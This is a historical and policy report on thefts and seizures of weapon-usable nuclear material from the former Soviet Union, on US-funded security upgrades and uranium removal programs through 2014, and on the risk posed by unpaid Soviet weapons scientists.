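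The thieves hid the rods in a garage for several months while they looked for a customer. In June 1994 the brother of one of them asked a co-worker to help find a buyer, and the co-worker told the authorities. The case ended in court, but published records of it conflict. Ewell (1998), in *NIS Nuclear Smuggling since 1995*, records sentences of three and a half years for the two main thieves. Deutch (1996), in *Chronology of Nuclear Smuggling Incidents*, a list in his testimony as CIA director, records a suspended sentence for the officer, because he had confessed, and three years in a labour camp for two accomplices. The list also has a second entry for what seems to be the same theft, which gives the material as 4.5 kilograms of uranium-238, useless as bomb fuel.

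### Munich and Prague, 1994

On 10 August 1994, German police at Munich airport seized 560 grams of mixed uranium and plutonium oxide, including 363 grams of plutonium-239, that had arrived on a Lufthansa flight from Moscow. The courier later testified that he had paid $2,000 for a sample in June and bought the rest in August, and that he got the suitcase through the Moscow airport by kicking it along the far side of the customs desk. His customer was an undercover policeman. A court sentenced him and two other brokers to between three years and four years ten months in prison.

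Russia's atomic energy ministry, Minatom, denied that the plutonium was Russian. Scientists at a European laboratory in Karlsruhe found rod-shaped plutonium particles and hexagonal uranium particles in the powder, which pointed to an unusual production process. They also concluded that experts had handled the powder. They could not identify the plant it came from, because neither Russia nor the United States would give an international data bank the reference samples needed for a match.

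In Landshut, another Bavarian town, the same undercover buyer had asked Gustav Illich, a Slovak musician who also traded in weapons, for uranium or plutonium. Most of what Illich and his contacts found was useless for a bomb. But one 0.8-gram sample, from a group in Prague, was HEU enriched to 87.7 percent.

Alexander Scherbinin, a Russian with business debts, had taken the group's uranium to Prague by train through Minsk and Warsaw. He carried it in two metal cylinders hung inside the legs of his oversized trousers, and stood at the window during border checks. He then hid the cylinders in some bushes for more than a month. Acting on an anonymous tip, Czech police found 2.7 kilograms of uranium of the same enrichment in a parked car on 14 December. Four people received sentences of three to nine years.

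Frontline's reporters connected the cases through Eduard Baranov, a trader in Obninsk. A confidential letter from the Russian security service, the FSB, named him as a suspect in the Munich sale, and the Czech detective on the Prague case recognized his photograph. The detective said Baranov had admitted recruiting his neighbour Scherbinin but had refused to say who gave him the uranium. Russian officials at the interview did not press him. These links make Obninsk the likely source of all three batches, although no court or laboratory has established it.

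Russian officials accused Western agents of creating an artificial market with such stings. They had a point about the plutonium, since the courier bought it only after a policeman had asked for some. The Prague uranium is harder to explain that way, because Baranov said he had hidden it for six months before he sent Scherbinin abroad. Someone had probably stolen it by the end of 1993.

The sellers also promised much more than they delivered. The Munich group offered 11 kilograms of plutonium, and the Prague group said it could supply 40 kilograms of HEU in one shipment. Neither amount has turned up.

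### Sukhumi, 1992 to 1997

The Vekua Institute of Physics and Technology was in Sukhumi, the capital of Abkhazia, which broke away from Georgia in a war that began in 1992. An inventory that year recorded up to 2 kilograms of 90 percent HEU at the institute. The fighting and its aftermath kept inspectors out until December 1997, when a Russian team found the buildings abandoned and the uranium gone. IAEA inspectors found none in 2001 either.

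Valter Kashiya, a senior official of the institute, said in 2001 that only 655 grams had gone missing and that it had been recovered in Poland. A year later he said that 655 grams was his own laboratory's share and that the whole institute might have had 2 kilograms or more. Neither Poland nor Georgia has acknowledged any recovery, and Georgia did not report the loss to the IAEA.

The two kilograms of uranium missing from Sukhumi are less than a tenth of the amount the IAEA assumes is needed for a bomb. Still, this is the only known case in which weapon-grade uranium disappeared and stayed missing, and it followed the most complete breakdown of authority. Neither Georgia nor Russia could send anyone to check the store in Sukhumi, whereas Podolsk still had police at its railway station.

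### The other known cases

The table gives the remaining incidents from Potter and Sokova's list. Most of the sources are probable rather than proven.

| Place and date of discovery | Material | Likely source | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vilnius, Lithuania, May 1993 | About 150 g of 50% HEU | Obninsk | Police found it embedded in a four-tonne shipment of beryllium in a bank vault |
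| Andreeva Guba, Russia, July 1993 | 1.8 kg of 36% HEU | Naval fuel store | Security forces noticed that fuel rods were missing |
| St Petersburg, March 1994 (doubtful) | 3.05 kg of 90% HEU | Elektrostal | FSB reported arresting three sellers |
| Tengen, Germany, May 1994 | 6.15 g of plutonium | Possibly Arzamas-16 | Police were searching a flat over another matter |
| Landshut, Germany, June 1994 | 0.8 g of 87.7% HEU | Obninsk | Police sting |
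| Moscow, June 1995 | 1.7 kg of 21% HEU | Elektrostal | FSB sting |
| Chelyabinsk region, December 1998 | 18.5 kg of HEU, enrichment unknown | Unnamed nuclear site | **Foiled attempt:** FSB said it stopped a group of employees before they removed anything |
| Dunav Most, Bulgaria, May 1999 | 10 g of 76% HEU | Unknown | Customs officers searched a car |
| Kara-Balta, Kyrgyzstan, October 1999 | 1.5 g of plutonium | Unknown | Security officers caught two people selling it |
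| Batumi, Georgia, April 2000 | 920 g of 30% HEU | Unknown | Police arrested four suspects |
| Elektrostal, Russia, May 2000 (doubtful) | 3.7 kg of 21% HEU | Elektrostal or a Moscow institute | Police detained a resident trying to sell it |
| Tbilisi, Georgia, September 2000 | 0.4 g of plutonium | Unknown | Police arrested one person |
| Paris, July 2001 | About 5 g of 70–80% HEU | Unknown | Police arrested three men |

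Insiders committed most of the thefts that investigators could trace to a site. Zaitseva and Hand, who worked with a Stanford University database of some 700 incidents, counted seven known thefts or attempted thefts of weapon-usable material, six of them by insiders. The insiders were technicians, workers, sailors and junior officers. One Elektrostal employee carried out 1.7 kilograms of uranium in a shopping bag full of apples while the exit monitors were out of order. A relative of a St Petersburg butcher reportedly smuggled highly enriched uranium out of the same plant in protective gloves, and the butcher kept it in his refrigerator.

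Of the ten cases from 1992 to 1995, only the theft at Andreeva Guba was discovered because someone responsible for guarding the material noticed a loss, while the other nine were discovered through tips, stings and luck.

### Problems with the case lists

The IAEA's database relies on government reports, and governments left cases out. By 2002 it contained neither the Sukhumi loss nor the thefts at Podolsk, Andreeva Guba and Sevmorput. For 1993 to 2001 it listed 8.73 kilograms of stolen and recovered HEU and plutonium, while the Stanford database listed over 40. Potter and Sokova's total is also above 40 kilograms, but 18.5 of those never left the site in Chelyabinsk. In October 2001, officials of the Russian nuclear regulator described a recent "loss of nuclear material" and rated it at the top of their ten-step scale of seriousness. It might have been a theft or a bookkeeping error, and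 Russia had not reported it to the IAEA.

Newspapers, by contrast, overstated the danger. In July 2001 they reported that police in Batumi had seized 1.7 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium, but it turned out to be low-enriched. Most entries in Deutch's chronology concern natural or depleted uranium, caesium and other substances that could contaminate a street but not produce a nuclear explosion. The total number of such reports is therefore alarming but a poor measure of how much bomb material was stolen.

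Official statements from Moscow are no more reliable. In October 1995 an Interior Ministry general said that none of the 16 known thefts involved material fit for weapons, although a Russian court had convicted Smirnov more than two years earlier. In 1999 Minatom's head of nuclear accounting cited 52 thefts. In 2000 a deputy minister cited at least 23 attempts in ten years.

Some Russian analysts suspect that officials invented or altered the St Petersburg case so that Moscow would have something to give the IAEA. There are also doubts about the Chelyabinsk case, because the regional FSB chief announced his success two days before Russia's annual holiday for the security services, and nobody has reported a trial. But a Minatom official later confirmed the incident, and some American government analysts believed it. If it happened as described, it was the most serious case, because a group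 of insiders tried to steal nearly enough HEU for a bomb.

The timing of seizures is also an unreliable guide to the timing of thefts. Seizures almost stopped between mid-1995 and 1998, and Ewell considered several explanations. American money was improving security at more sites, and publicity may have deterred thieves. But smugglers might also have become more skilful, or kept previously stolen material hidden. Western agencies had become less willing to run stings after the German parliament investigated why a passenger plane had carried plutonium to Munich. Fewer undercover buyers would mean fewer seizures even if the number of thefts stayed the same.

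### Seizures since 2001

Later cases have been small. Georgian authorities seized about 170 grams of HEU in 2003, 80 grams in 2006 and 18 grams in 2010, and police in Moldova seized about 4 grams in 2011. The four seizures total less than 300 grams. In the last three cases, undercover officers posed as buyers, and the sellers presented the uranium as a sample from a larger stock, but investigators never found one.

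The IAEA's newest totals are far larger because they cover all radioactive material. Governments reported 4,626 incidents from 1993 through 2025, including 730 thefts or attempted thefts, according to Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026). Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026) reports that 359 of the incidents, or nearly 8 percent, were probably connected with trafficking or malicious use. In an earlier IAEA breakdown, only 14 percent of all incidents involved nuclear material, and the number of such cases was falling. Power Technology's *IAEA reports 189 nuclear and radioactive material incidents in 2019* noted that just 12 of the trafficking cases up to 2019 involved enriched uranium and two involved plutonium.

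Reports of organized trafficking have been rare in recent years. The IAEA (2025) linked three of the 147 incidents reported for 2024 to probable trafficking or malicious use and could not determine the intent behind another 21. A year earlier, it said that no well-organized case involving experienced perpetrators had occurred for almost a decade (BusinessLIVE, *Trafficking of radioactive material limited, IAEA data shows*, 2024). These findings depend on governments noticing losses and choosing to report them.

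### The dispute over the size of the danger

Around 2001 the US Energy Department judged about 603 tonnes of Russian weapon-usable material outside warheads to be at risk of theft. An uncertainty of 0.1 percent in the accounts for that stock would amount to 603 kilograms, enough for about 24 bombs at 25 kilograms each. The confirmed cases of 1992 to 1995 involved about 15 kilograms of highly enriched uranium at various levels of enrichment, including the doubtful St Petersburg batch. That uranium contained about 8.4 kilograms of uranium-235, compared with 22.5 kilograms in a 25-kilogram bomb charge enriched to 90 percent.

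The 603 kilograms measures the uncertainty in the accounts, and nobody has shown that any of it is missing. Part of the stock was plutonium, and much of the stock was in easily counted items, which would reduce the uncertainty. But 0.1 percent is too low for a plant like Mayak, which accepted losses up to eight times as high. Either way, thefts on the known scale were much too small to show up in the national accounts.

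Some people think the seizures are only the visible part of the problem, because nearly all the thieves who were caught had got the material out undetected and gave themselves away while trying to sell it. A thief who had a private buyer, or who waited, would not appear on any list of known thefts. Some thieves do wait. In 1992, thieves took a whole fuel assembly from Lithuania's Ignalina power station by tying it under a staff bus, and pieces of it were still turning up five years later. There were also better-connected insiders. The director of an isotope factory at Mayak had his staff falsify customs papers and exported radioactive iridium for at least two years, until one shipment happened to go through a customs post with more experienced staff. The Director of Central Intelligence concluded in 2002 that undetected smuggling had occurred, but could not say how much.

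Sceptics such as the political scientist John Mueller, author of *Atomic Obsession* (2010), stress that the known thieves were amateurs and that there were no real buyers. The record supports both points. In most of the early cases the customers were police or intelligence officers. Zaitseva and Hand found no hard evidence tying organized crime to nuclear smuggling, and although al-Qaeda tried to buy nuclear material, it seems to have usually bought the wrong kind. There are hints of other demand, including a military prosecutor's claim that a smuggling ring offered Russian naval officers up to $1 million per kilogram of HEU. None of these leads shows that a government or terrorist group obtained stolen Russian bomb material.

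Stings and chance arrests mostly catch amateurs, so the amateurishness of the known thieves is weaker evidence against professional theft than it seems. The lack of known buyers is stronger evidence. In more than thirty years, no bomb or weapons program has come to light that used material stolen from the former Soviet Union. Some thefts very likely went undetected, given how easily Smirnov managed his. An undetected theft of enough material for a bomb is possible, but the evidence for one is mainly sellers' promises.

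## Repairing security at nuclear sites, 1993 to 2026

In 1993, the year after police arrested Smirnov at Podolsk station, the United States agreed to help Russia protect its civilian nuclear material. Until January 1995, Minatom would not let the American officials running this effort into any site with HEU or plutonium. American weapons laboratories started later but dealt directly with Russian institutes, and by the end of 1995 they had improved security at five sites.

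### Two routes into Russia

The Defense Department used Nunn-Lugar money to pay for the government-to-government program, which worked through agreements with Russia, Ukraine and Kazakhstan, and from 1995 with Belarus. GAO found that by the end of September 1995 the department had committed $59.2 million but spent only $3.8 million. For Russia, it had committed $27.5 million and spent $2 million.

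Minatom caused much of the delay. In March 1994 the Americans proposed starting at two plants that made HEU fuel. Minatom refused, saying the two sides first needed experience with low-enriched uranium, and the Americans settled for one production line for low-enriched uranium at Elektrostal. That summer Russian officials also resisted a plan for quick repairs at the most important sites. American rules added to the delay. The program had to buy American goods and services wherever feasible, and the agreements had to give American auditors the right to inspect the work.

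The Energy Department opened the laboratory route in April 1994. By September 1995 it had spent $14.3 million of the $17.1 million it had obligated, or 84 percent, compared with 6 percent on the government route.

The laboratories were faster mainly because they needed fewer approvals. An American laboratory could sign a contract with a Russian institute for a specific product, such as a set of exit monitors, and pay after its own specialists had checked the result. It could buy Russian equipment and did not have to negotiate formal audit rights with a ministry. While the Energy Department waited for $15 million from the Defense Department, it spent $8.2 million of its own money.

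Cooperation between American and Russian specialists also helped win over cautious managers. In March 1995 scientists from both countries demonstrated a model security system at Arzamas-16, with computerized accounts, cameras and equipment for finding lost material. It did not directly protect any HEU or plutonium, but afterward more of Minatom's weapons plants became interested in taking part. At Chelyabinsk-70, Russia's other warhead design laboratory, officials were already worried about who could enter a key area, and the Americans helped them install exit monitors from June 1995.

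Defense Department officials objected to the comparison, arguing that the two programs complemented each other. Spending figures also understate what the government program did. GAO found in an earlier audit that Nunn-Lugar contractors had completed work worth almost twice the recorded spending. Even doubled, the $3.8 million is only 13 percent of the money obligated.

A better defence of the government route is that the laboratories began in easier places. Their first projects were at a small reactor in the Kurchatov Institute, which did not belong to Minatom, and at a civilian institute in Obninsk. When American teams later tried to work throughout the weapons complex, they met the same resistance. In February 2001, according to GAO, they still could not enter 93 of the complex's 127 buildings that needed better security. They also could not enter 11 of the 89 civilian buildings, but they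 could enter all 36 of the navy's fuel storage buildings. At Elektrostal, where employees had stolen HEU, the Americans could still work only on low-enriched uranium, although a 1995 agreement had included the HEU line.

### The upgrade at Obninsk

In 1995 the Energy Department set up the material protection program, which took over both routes the following year. Its teams usually upgraded a building in two phases, as they did at the Institute of Physics and Power Engineering in Obninsk, the likely source of several stolen batches.

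The rapid phase normally took six to 12 months and was meant to make theft harder straight away. Workers at Obninsk bricked up windows and fitted vault doors, stronger locks and access controls. The Americans also supplied radiation monitors to check people and vehicles at the exits. Rapid upgrades usually included a rule that two people be present whenever anyone handled the material.

The full phase normally took another 18 to 24 months and typically added motion detectors, cameras, a central alarm station and computerized accounts. At Obninsk the accounts had to cover the reactor's uncounted fuel disks. Staff were to put a bar code on each disk and measure its radiation. The codes would show whether a disk was missing, and the measurements would help reveal whether someone had replaced one with a dummy. Staff also sealed rarely used material in containers, which made later inventories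 quicker because they could check the seals instead of measuring everything again.

The institute also moved its weapon-usable material from 22 buildings into seven, which left fewer buildings to guard. Luch, where Smirnov had worked, moved its material from 28 buildings into four.

Progress was still slow. More than six years after the Americans arrived in Obninsk, eight of the 12 buildings on their list had at least partial security systems. The program also aimed for a lower level of security than American standards required. To cover more material with its budget, it concentrated on stopping single employees and small groups of thieves, and gave less attention to terrorists with explosives.

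Some of the best improvements were simple. At Mayak, the program laid interlocking one-ton concrete blocks over trenches that held more than 5,000 containers of plutonium. By 2001 the blocks covered over 15 tonnes of plutonium. The blocks needed no electricity or spare parts.

### Flying the uranium out of Kazakhstan

A government can pay once to remove nuclear material instead of paying every year to guard it. The Americans had a chance to do this at the Ulba plant in Ust-Kamenogorsk, Kazakhstan, which held uranium left over from an abandoned Soviet submarine project. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Project Sapphire* describes how Kazakh officials found the uranium among about 2,000 tons of radioactive material and soon realized they could not look after it properly.

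Andy Weber, a diplomat at the American embassy, saw the uranium in March 1994 and pressed his government to secure it, according to the National Security Archive (2014). A team of 31 Americans arrived in October to pack it under the code name Project Sapphire. The US Defense Threat Reduction Agency's declassified *Project Sapphire After Action Report* lists metal chunks, oxide pellets, fuel rods, contaminated graphite and production waste. Together they weighed about 2,200 kilograms and filled 1,032 containers.

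The team worked 12 hours a day, six days a week, from 14 October to 11 November and repacked everything into 448 shipping containers. Bad weather, mechanical faults and outdated forecasts then delayed the aircraft for several days. Two cargo planes flew the uranium to Delaware on 20 and 21 November, refuelling three times in the air, and trucks took it to Oak Ridge, Tennessee.

According to the after-action report, team members phoned home over the local telephone system and discussed classified details in the hotel, where foreigners could hear them. The amount of uranium is uncertain. The report gives about 600 kilograms of uranium-235 alone, while Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Ulba Metallurgical Plant* gives 581 kilograms for all the highly enriched uranium.

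Sapphire was quick because Kazakhstan's government wanted the uranium gone, while few Russian institutes wanted to part with theirs. The Ulba plant stayed in business, and in 2017 the IAEA opened a storage site there for a reserve of low-enriched uranium. RFE/RL's *Project Sapphire* reported that in 2026 Kazakhstan offered to store Iran's enriched uranium at the plant as part of a possible peace deal between Iran and the United States.

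### Diluting warhead uranium into reactor fuel

The largest removal of Russian HEU was a commercial sale. In February 1993 the United States and Russia agreed that Russia would dilute 500 tonnes of HEU from dismantled warheads over 20 years, and that American companies would buy the diluted uranium as reactor fuel.

The dilution is simple arithmetic. Suppose a plant has one kilogram of uranium enriched to 90 percent and wants fuel enriched to 4.4 percent. If it dilutes with uranium enriched to 1.5 percent, the amount *x* that it needs satisfies:

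0.90 + 0.015*x* = 0.044(1 + *x*)

This gives about 29.5 kilograms, so one kilogram of weapon-grade uranium becomes roughly 30 kilograms of fuel. A thief would need an enrichment plant to turn the fuel back into bomb material.

When Russia's atomic energy ministry concluded the contract in January 1994, its minister, Viktor Mikhailov, suggested that the Americans were taking advantage of Russia's situation and said the battle for world uranium markets had become "a genuine hot war". The sale still continued until the last shipment reached Baltimore in December 2013. Its fuel provided about a third of the enrichment services that American reactors needed, according to the US Energy Information Administration's *Megatons to Megawatts program will conclude at the end of 2013* (2013). Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory estimated that the fuel had supplied 10 percent of American electricity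 since 2000. Because power companies paid for the fuel, the deal had no net cost for American taxpayers.

White House spokesperson Caitlin Hayden (2013) said the fuel came from 20,000 Russian warheads. That figure is a conversion from the weight of the uranium, not a count of warheads. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that monitored the dilution, equated 30 tonnes of highly enriched uranium (HEU) with 1,200 weapons, or 25 kilograms each. At that rate, 500 tonnes equals 20,000 weapons.

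The sale disposed of about 40 percent of the weapon-grade uranium that Podvig estimates the Soviet Union made. But the uranium came from warheads, where it had been better protected than material in civilian stores. The deal therefore did more to keep the poorly secured stockpile from growing than to remove uranium from the research institutes.

The Energy Department tried to empty the buildings with a smaller program that paid Russian sites to convert highly enriched uranium into low-enriched uranium. By December 2000 it had converted 1.6 tonnes, about as much as the warhead deal usually handled in three weeks, and had not emptied any building. Institutes had a reason to keep their material because staff who worked with weapon-usable material received higher pay, longer holidays and early retirement. The security upgrades gave some institutes another reason to keep material they might otherwise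 have given up. Officials at Luch, which did some of the conversion, struggled to find uranium because other sites expected more American money if they kept theirs.

### Counting the secured buildings

In September 1995 the White House told the Energy Department to finish its upgrades by 2002, and the department expected to spend $400 million. By 2001 it expected to finish installing equipment in 2011 and to support the sites until 2020, at a total cost of $2.2 billion. It now had about three times as many Russian buildings to secure, Minatom had kept it out of many of them, and the 1998 financial crisis had left the sites unable to pay for upkeep.

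GAO's audits give the clearest picture of the program's progress.

| | February 2001 | End of September 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries counted | Russia | Russia and other former Soviet states |
| Buildings with at least rapid upgrades | 115 | 175 |
| Buildings with completed upgrades | 81 | 124 |
| Material in these buildings | 192 tonnes | About 300 tonnes |
| Buildings on the department's list | 252 | 210 |

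In 2001, 192 of the 603 tonnes of nuclear material outside warheads, about a third, had some new protection. Only 86 tonnes, about a seventh of the total, had all the protection that the program planned.

The count rose from 115 of 252 buildings to 175 of 210 by 2006, but this overstates the progress because the department had changed what it counted. Fifteen of the 175 buildings were outside Russia, and at some large plants the department counted each separate storage or handling area as a building. The list of 210 also left out buildings where the department had no permission to work.

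By then the Energy and Defense Departments had also helped Russia protect 62 warhead sites, and they planned to reach 97 by the end of 2008. The work, including safer transport, had cost about $920 million. American teams often saw little of these sites. In 2001 they had physical access to only seven of the navy's 42, and at others they could only look from outside and rely on photographs and written assurances from Russian officers.

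### What the auditors disputed

In its 2007 audit, GAO objected that the Energy Department called any building "secure" once it had received rapid upgrades, although 51 of the 175 buildings counted this way still lacked the remaining upgrades. Department officials replied that rapid upgrades reduced some risks. They accepted that the measure could be confusing and promised to change it, but the department used it again in its February 2007 budget request.

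GAO had the better argument. Most of the measures against insiders, including bar codes and computerized inventories, came in the full phase. Insiders had committed nearly all the thefts that investigators could trace, and an insider like Smirnov could still steal from a building that had new locks but kept its accounts on paper.

The auditors worried more about the two sites where Russia assembled and dismantled its warheads than about any labelling problem. The Energy Department believed these sites held hundreds of tonnes of weapon-usable material. In November 2004 the department showed senior Russian officials around Pantex, the Texas plant that does the same work for the United States, hoping for a visit in return. Rosatom, which had replaced Minatom, refused. It also turned down help that did not require American visits, and said it was not interested in cooperating at these sites.

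GAO also doubted that the sites would keep the equipment working. On visits to nine sites for the 2001 audit, its staff saw several good systems, but also found problems at three places:

- One site left the gate to its central storage building open and unguarded during the day, so that employees would not have to use the combination locks.
- At another, guards ignored the metal detectors when the visitors set them off, the exit monitors were not working, and anyone could have cut the exposed alarm cables.
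- A third had received heavy containers that could be bolted to the floor, but left some of them empty and kept material in the old ones.

The Energy Department accepted GAO's recommendation to monitor the systems over the long term. It bought cameras that would let Russian officials check whether guards were at their posts and staff were following the rules. Rosatom would not allow them at its sites, and 367 cameras went into storage, where they remained in 2007.

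Rosatom's deputy head said in September 2006 that Russia no longer needed American help and found it easier to pay for its own projects. But managers at three of the four civilian institutes that GAO visited did not know how they would maintain the equipment once American support ended. None of the four belonged to Rosatom, which refused to let the auditors into its own sites after they had arrived in Russia. Both claims may have been true, since Rosatom had far more money than a research institute with an old reactor.

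### American money and Russia's recovery

Some of the improvement had little to do with the United States. *Renewing the Partnership*, by Bunn, Bukharin and Luongo, reported in 2001 that higher oil prices, a weaker rouble, modest growth and better tax collection had put the Russian budget into surplus. Nuclear workers were being paid more, and on time. Guards no longer left their posts to look for food, and sites could pay for the electricity that ran their alarms. President Vladimir Putin's government had also strengthened security at some sites. All three authors wanted a larger American program, which makes their account of Russia's own contribution more convincing.

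The American program could not have solved the pay problem, because its rules barred it from paying guards' salaries. Its equipment also cannot explain why seizures of stolen material almost stopped in mid-1995, because by January 1996 the government route had completed no projects and the laboratories had worked on only a few buildings.

But Russia still spent little on counting its nuclear material after its budget improved. In September 2000 the Russian cabinet agreed that a national inventory system would cost about $70 million, then provided $2.3 million. The United States had by then spent $558 million on the material protection program in Russia. Bunn and colleagues explained that site managers did not make up the shortfall themselves because money spent on security could not go to work that might earn money, and they faced no serious penalty for neglecting security.

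At one site, the Americans finished their upgrades in 1998 but could not return from 1999 until 2002, while Russia's finances were improving. When they came back, the equipment was in severe disrepair, and the Energy Department had to spend about $800,000 to fix it. This is only one case, but it suggests that economic recovery alone was not enough to keep equipment maintained without American involvement.

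Russia's recovery probably did more than American money to end the emergency of the late 1990s, because an alarm is useless without electricity or a guard to answer it. American money mattered more for protection against insiders. Without it, many sites would probably have lacked exit monitors, proper seals and computerized accounts for years.

### The end of cooperation, 2013 and 2014

The main agreement authorizing American nuclear aid in Russia expired in June 2013. Work at the sites continued under a separate international agreement, and the United States planned to gradually hand responsibility to Russia by January 2018. After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, the United States imposed sanctions, and that December Russia ended nearly all the cooperation.

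The break left some projects unfinished and stopped others before they began. GAO learned in its 2020 audit that one site still had several kilometres of fencing, guard towers and sensors to complete. Russia ended cooperation before signing contracts for two projects at another site, a $1 million plan to move its guards closer to the material and a $300,000 update of its alarm software.

Congress also made the work harder to resume. Since the 2015 fiscal year, it has largely barred NNSA from paying for new work in Russia unless the energy secretary grants a waiver. No secretary had granted one by 2020. Russia would discuss nuclear security only if the United States also discussed nuclear energy, safety and science.

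### What outsiders know now

For the 2020 audit, GAO relied on American records and on interviews with officials, laboratory staff and six independent experts. The Russian government declined GAO's requests for interviews, and the CIA did not provide the threat information GAO asked for. The American records were incomplete, so GAO could not calculate how much of the planned work the program had finished at its last 25 sites.

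American teams rated how well each site had been able to maintain its security systems, using seven points such as staff training, repairs and testing. Between the 2010 audit and the end of cooperation, the number of high ratings rose by about half and low ratings fell by about half. The teams still had concerns about money for upkeep, how quickly guards would respond, and whether sites tested their systems properly.

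Some of the people whom GAO interviewed thought Russia was now paying enough for security, while others doubted that it had replaced the lost American money. Russia had improved its regulations, partly through a small project with its nuclear regulator that continued after 2014, but outsiders did not know how well the sites followed them.

The independent experts considered theft by insiders the greatest danger. One said that the security services had tightened their hold on the closed cities, which might reduce that danger in the short term. The same expert warned that sites could then rely too heavily on guards and neglect their accounts of nuclear material, which had been the main weakness of the Soviet system.

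Outsiders know even less about conditions in 2025 and 2026. The American teams' last direct assessments of most sites are about 12 years old, and some of the cameras and monitors were already obsolete when the teams left. The IAEA's recent figures include few trafficking cases, which is somewhat reassuring, but a theft in Russia would appear there only if the site noticed it and the government reported it.

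## Unpaid weapons scientists and the programs that hired them, 1992 to 2001

By 1992 the closed borders and good pay that had kept Soviet weapons scientists at home were gone. The new exit monitors at Obninsk could detect uranium in a worker's pocket, but no equipment could stop a scientist from taking his knowledge abroad. Western governments feared that Iran, Iraq, Libya or North Korea would hire the people who had built the Soviet arsenal.

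### Pay and protest in the laboratories

Senior scientists' salaries fell below $50 a month in the early 1990s, according to *Swords into Market Shares* (Schweitzer, 2000). In late spring 1993, the two warhead design laboratories, Arzamas-16 and Chelyabinsk-70, went two months without paying their staff, who were growing vegetables to feed themselves. Employees at both laboratories held protest rallies in late June, and payments resumed. *Proliferation and the Former Soviet Union* (Office of Technology Assessment, 1994), a study for the US Congress, noted that a scientist with Russia's highest research degree earned less than a railway conductor.

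Vladimir Belugin, the scientific director of Arzamas-16, said in March 1993 that the laboratory had lost nobody despite many offers from the Middle East. After the June rally, he warned that it was risky to let such a place suffer and claimed that Iraq had offered $2 billion for a warhead. He gave no evidence for the offer, and he was asking for money at the time.

Conditions were worse by 1996. The staff of Chelyabinsk-70 had gone five months without pay, and their salaries, when paid, averaged about $30 a month. That October the laboratory's director, Vladimir Nechai, took his own life. He left a note giving shame as part of the reason, according to *Politics, bureaucracy, and the proliferation of nuclear knowledge* (Weiner, 2011). Thousands of workers elsewhere in the complex went on strike for back pay.

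Missile institutes were no better off. One in Moscow that had worked on missile defence shrank from more than 10,000 employees to 2,500 and survived by renting four floors to Chinese traders who sold leather jackets and furs. Representatives of Middle Eastern countries made offers to physicists at this and other Moscow institutes. The physicists, some of whom were ready to repair video recorders for a living, said they had turned them down.

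### Estimates of how many people mattered

In the early 1990s, officials in Washington commonly worried about 500 people who could lead a weapons program: 200 nuclear scientists, 200 rocket scientists and 100 specialists in chemical and biological weapons.

Glenn Schweitzer, the first executive director of the Moscow science centre described below, thought this was the wrong test. Nearly a million people had worked on Soviet nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and the missiles to deliver them. He estimated that 60,000 of them had skills a foreign program might want, because they had spent years building and testing real weapons. Of these, 30,000 came from the aerospace industry, 20,000 from the nuclear complex and 10,000 from chemical and biological work. By the late 1990s, perhaps a third were still making weapons, a third had retired or gone into business, and a third were looking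 for civilian uses for their skills.

*Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Christoff 2001), a GAO audit, put the number of Soviet weapons scientists at between 30,000 and 75,000. The range is wide because nobody outside Russia had a list and Russia would not supply one. GAO found that even in 2001 the State Department did not know how many senior scientists there were or where they all worked.

### Tacit knowledge and the value of technicians

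How people learn to make weapons explains the gap between 500 and 60,000. Much of the skill is tacit knowledge, which people gain by doing the work and pass on in person. Documents convey only part of it. A drawing gives a part's dimensions but rarely explains how an experienced machinist keeps the part from cracking, or how a test engineer can tell a faulty instrument from a faulty design. A weapons program needs many such skills, and no one person has them all, so a single defector is rarely enough to create one.

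Schweitzer argued that most of the countries in question already had program leaders, many of them trained at leading American and European universities. These countries were short of specialists who could fill in particular details. They needed even more the engineers and technicians who had turned a working device into a usable weapon, which takes electronics and mechanical engineering more than physics. At one former biological weapons laboratory near Moscow, the engineers had solved the difficult problem of dispersing bacteria for experiments on rats and mice.

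A technician could thus be more useful to a foreign program than a famous designer. A RAND Corporation study by Parachini, Mosher and colleagues (2005) also counted retirees and key administrative staff among the people with something to sell. If a country's own team was stuck on a single problem, one specialist could save it years.

### Ways for expertise to leave

The mass departure of weapons specialists from Russia that newspapers predicted in 1992 did not happen. After many Jewish specialists emigrated at the start of the decade, fewer than 1 percent of the remaining researchers left. In 1996 about 4,100 Russian researchers were working abroad on assignments of more than three months, and Schweitzer guessed that several hundred of them were in countries that worried the West. Those figures cover researchers of every kind, so they are weak evidence about weapons scientists.

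Schweitzer thought information was more likely to get out through short, officially approved trips than through emigration. A specialist could spend a week answering questions and return to his job and family without appearing in the emigration figures.

Others could work for foreign clients without travelling. The Office of Technology Assessment described reports that Russian scientists were working for China, some on site and some by e-mail, for around $24,000 a year, at least five times what they could earn at home. Chinese media reportedly claimed up to 3,000 recruits, a number nobody has confirmed. In *Bioweapons from Russia*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Jonathan Tucker called such remote work "moonlighting by modem". A remote adviser cannot watch technicians work, so he passes on less tacit knowledge. He is most useful to a client like China, which already had experienced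 engineers with specific questions.

People could also sell documents or parts. Written production methods would spare a buyer many failed experiments, and he would not have to make any component he bought finished.

Brokers saw a market for these scientists. In 1993 Schweitzer came across a leaflet from a Hong Kong company that claimed to have files on hundreds of Soviet missile and nuclear experts willing to work abroad. Six years later he still did not know whether the company had placed any of them.

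### The missile designers bound for North Korea

The best-known attempt at recruitment began in February 1992 in Miass, a town in the Urals. The Makeyev Design Bureau there had designed the Soviet navy's ballistic missiles and worked on the shorter-range Scud. Anatoliy Rubtsov, a Russian who worked for North Korea but posed as a government official, offered the bureau's engineers $1,500 to $4,000 a month. In August ten of them flew to North Korea to check that the offer was real. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Chronology of North Korea's Missile Trade and Developments* gives the fullest account of the episode.

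On 15 October police stopped 32 engineers at Moscow's Sheremetyevo airport. They stopped a second group on 5 November, which brought the total to 64. The authorities kept the first group at a rest house near Moscow for two months and then sent them home. After Russia threatened to suspend diplomatic relations, North Korea promised not to hire Russian missile and nuclear specialists.

The Office of Technology Assessment dates the arrests to December 1992, but a 2017 newspaper account dates them to the summer of 1993. The office also suspected a sting, because all the engineers had received visas and the police waited until they were about to board. But nobody seriously disputes that North Korea tried to hire a whole team, or that dozens of underpaid engineers agreed to go.

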